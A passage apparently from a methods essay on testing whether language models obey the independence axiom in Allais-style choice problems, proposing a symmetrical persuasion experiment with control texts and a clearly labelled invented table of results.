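| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.57 | 0.07 |

Kaur concludes that the models moved towards whichever argument they were given, which describes Command R and Mistral well. DeepSeek-R1 shifted a lot after arguments against the statements and hardly at all after arguments for them. Llama 3.2 became more favourable to the statements after either kind of argument, though it moved in the direction of the argument when the argument came after its first answer.

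If Kaur had used only supporting arguments, DeepSeek-R1 would have seemed impossible to persuade and Llama 3.2 easy to persuade. The experiment did not include irrelevant text for comparison, so adding any text might have produced Llama's odd result. The arguments, which GPT-4 wrote, may also have been better on one side than the other.

### A symmetrical test

An Allais test could combine these precautions. The researcher asks a model one half of a disguised pair, such as the first version of the sculpture problem, in a fresh conversation. After the model answers, the researcher makes four copies of the conversation and adds an argument for the axiom to the first, an argument for Allais choices to the second, an irrelevant text of the same length to the third, and nothing to the fourth. All four end with the same request to reconsider the question and give a final choice, which may be the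 same as before. The researcher repeats this procedure for the other half of the pair in separate conversations.

The argument for the axiom could be:

> If two options lead to the same result in some cases, your choice makes no difference in those cases, so only the cases where the results differ can give you a reason to prefer one option.

The argument for Allais choices could be:

> Even when two options lead to the same result in some cases, you choose before you know which case will occur. Those cases affect how risky each option is as a whole, so all possible results can matter, including the shared ones.

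Both arguments have 37 words and the same opening, and neither names a route, mentions Savage or Allais, or tells the model what to do. The irrelevant text could be 37 words on how mills make paper. A single pair might still be unbalanced because one text is better written, so the researcher should use several arguments on each side.

The researcher shows every model both arguments, whatever it chose at first. This also tests how a model that made Allais choices responds to an argument for them, which Slovic and Tversky's procedure could not show. Each argument goes in a separate copy of the conversation, so the first can't affect the response to the second, as it could with a person who remembers both.

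The model needs to be able to reason before its final choice, because Lee's results depended heavily on reply length. The answer-format instruction should also stay in the same place in every copy.

In this procedure the model never sees its answers to both halves together, so to follow the axiom it has to recognize on its own that the inspected shipments don't matter. A second version could show the model both answers and ask both questions again, as the human experiments did. That would test whether the model resolves a conflict once it is shown one, which is easier than recognizing unaided that the shipments don't matter.

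### An invented result

Suppose a researcher tries this on two models with 100 disguised pairs, asking each question enough times to distinguish a violation from random variation. The following figures are invented.

| Text before the final choice | Model 1: pairs with Allais choices | Model 2: pairs with Allais choices |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the request | 30% | 30% |
| Irrelevant text | 30% | 30% |
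| Argument for the axiom | 10% | 10% |
| Argument for Allais choices | 60% | 30% |

Both models follow the argument for the axiom, but the last row shows that only Model 1 also follows the argument against it. The researcher would have missed this difference by testing only the argument for the axiom.

The argument for the axiom had a stronger effect on Model 1 than Allais's argument, measured by the share of pairs that each could have changed. Allais's argument produced the larger shift, 30 points compared with 20, but Model 1 started with 70 consistent pairs and only 30 inconsistent ones. About 43% of the consistent pairs became inconsistent after Allais's argument, while two thirds of the inconsistent pairs became consistent after the argument for the axiom. These shares assume that no pairs changed in the opposite direction.

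A modest effect on Model 2 could also have gone unnoticed, even though its rate stayed at 30%. If each row used a different set of 100 pairs, the margin of error on the difference between two rates of 30% would be about 13 points either way. Using the same pairs in every row would usually narrow the margin.

Counting violations can also hide an argument's effect. Allais's argument might make a model more cautious in general, and a model that always takes the safer option obeys the axiom. A finer measure in the sculpture problem is k, the number of clear days in 100 at which the model is undecided between the routes. Suppose k is 32 when the southern route guarantees a timely arrival and 27 when it doesn't. If Allais's argument raises these to 33 and 32, the model has become more cautious, but the gap that shows an Allais preference has shrunk from 5 to 1, so an argument for Allais choices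 has made the model more consistent with independence.

### Why a one-sided response is hard to interpret

Model 2's responses to the two arguments may reflect its training data rather than a judgement that the argument for the axiom is better. That data probably contained many defences of the axiom, and many descriptions of Allais choices as a paradox or an error. The argument for the axiom might then work because it resembles text that usually leads to a consistent answer, and the argument for Allais choices might fail because textbooks tend to present it as a view to be explained away. Removing the names and technical terms makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

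Giving the model a bad argument for the axiom can test whether the quality of the reasoning matters. For instance, the argument could be that shared results don't matter because leaving them out makes the comparison shorter. If this lowers violations from 30% to 12%, and Savage's reasoning lowers them to 10%, the quality of the reasoning made little difference. If violations stay near 30% with the bad argument but fall to 10% with Savage's, the model is at least responding to something in Savage's argument. A bad argument for Allais choices would be a useful check on Model 1.

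The two arguments also differ in how much they constrain choices. The axiom requires matching answers, and the argument for it suggests an easy way to find them, by crossing out the shared cases. Allais's argument permits answers that don't match but doesn't require them, so a model that accepted it might go on choosing as before. To detect such a change of view, the researcher should also ask the model, in a further copy of the conversation, whether its choices ought to satisfy the axiom.

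A model's stated view of the axiom may change more readily than its choices do. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in up to 72.7% of cases after persuasion with relevant information. Stated beliefs and behaviour matched only partly, so a model might give up the axiom when asked about it but choose as before, or change its choices but still endorse the axiom.

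### Carrying the argument to a new choice

If an argument has changed how a model thinks about shared outcomes, the change should extend to problems that the conversation hasn't mentioned. To test this, the researcher can copy the conversation twice more after the final choice about the sculpture and ask one half of a new disguised pair in each copy. The researcher can then compare the answers with those from copies that contain the irrelevant text.

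The new pair could be about a hiker choosing between a ridge path and a valley path to a viewpoint. Out of 100 days, 33 are clear, 1 is foggy and 66 are rainy. The ridge path gives the best view on a clear day and no view in fog, while the valley path gives an ordinary view in both. When it rains, both paths give the ordinary view in the first choice of the pair and no view in the second. Since rain makes no difference between the paths in either choice, the axiom requires the hiker to choose the same path in both.

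If the argument for the axiom reduces Allais choices about the sculpture but not about the hiker, the model has probably revised an answer without adopting a general rule. If it reduces them in both cases, the model has applied the argument to a new case, although the argument is still in its input.

A third version of the hiker problem can detect a model that has learned only to ignore the weather. When it rains, a hiker on the ridge path now sees nothing, while one on the valley path still gets the ordinary view. Because the paths now differ on rainy days, the axiom gives no reason to ignore those days. The ridge path offers a 33% chance of the best view and otherwise nothing, and the valley path offers the ordinary view for certain. Anyone who values the ordinary view at more than a third of the best one should take the valley path. A model that ignores the rainy days anyway will compare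 the paths only on the other 34 days, where the ridge path can easily look better.
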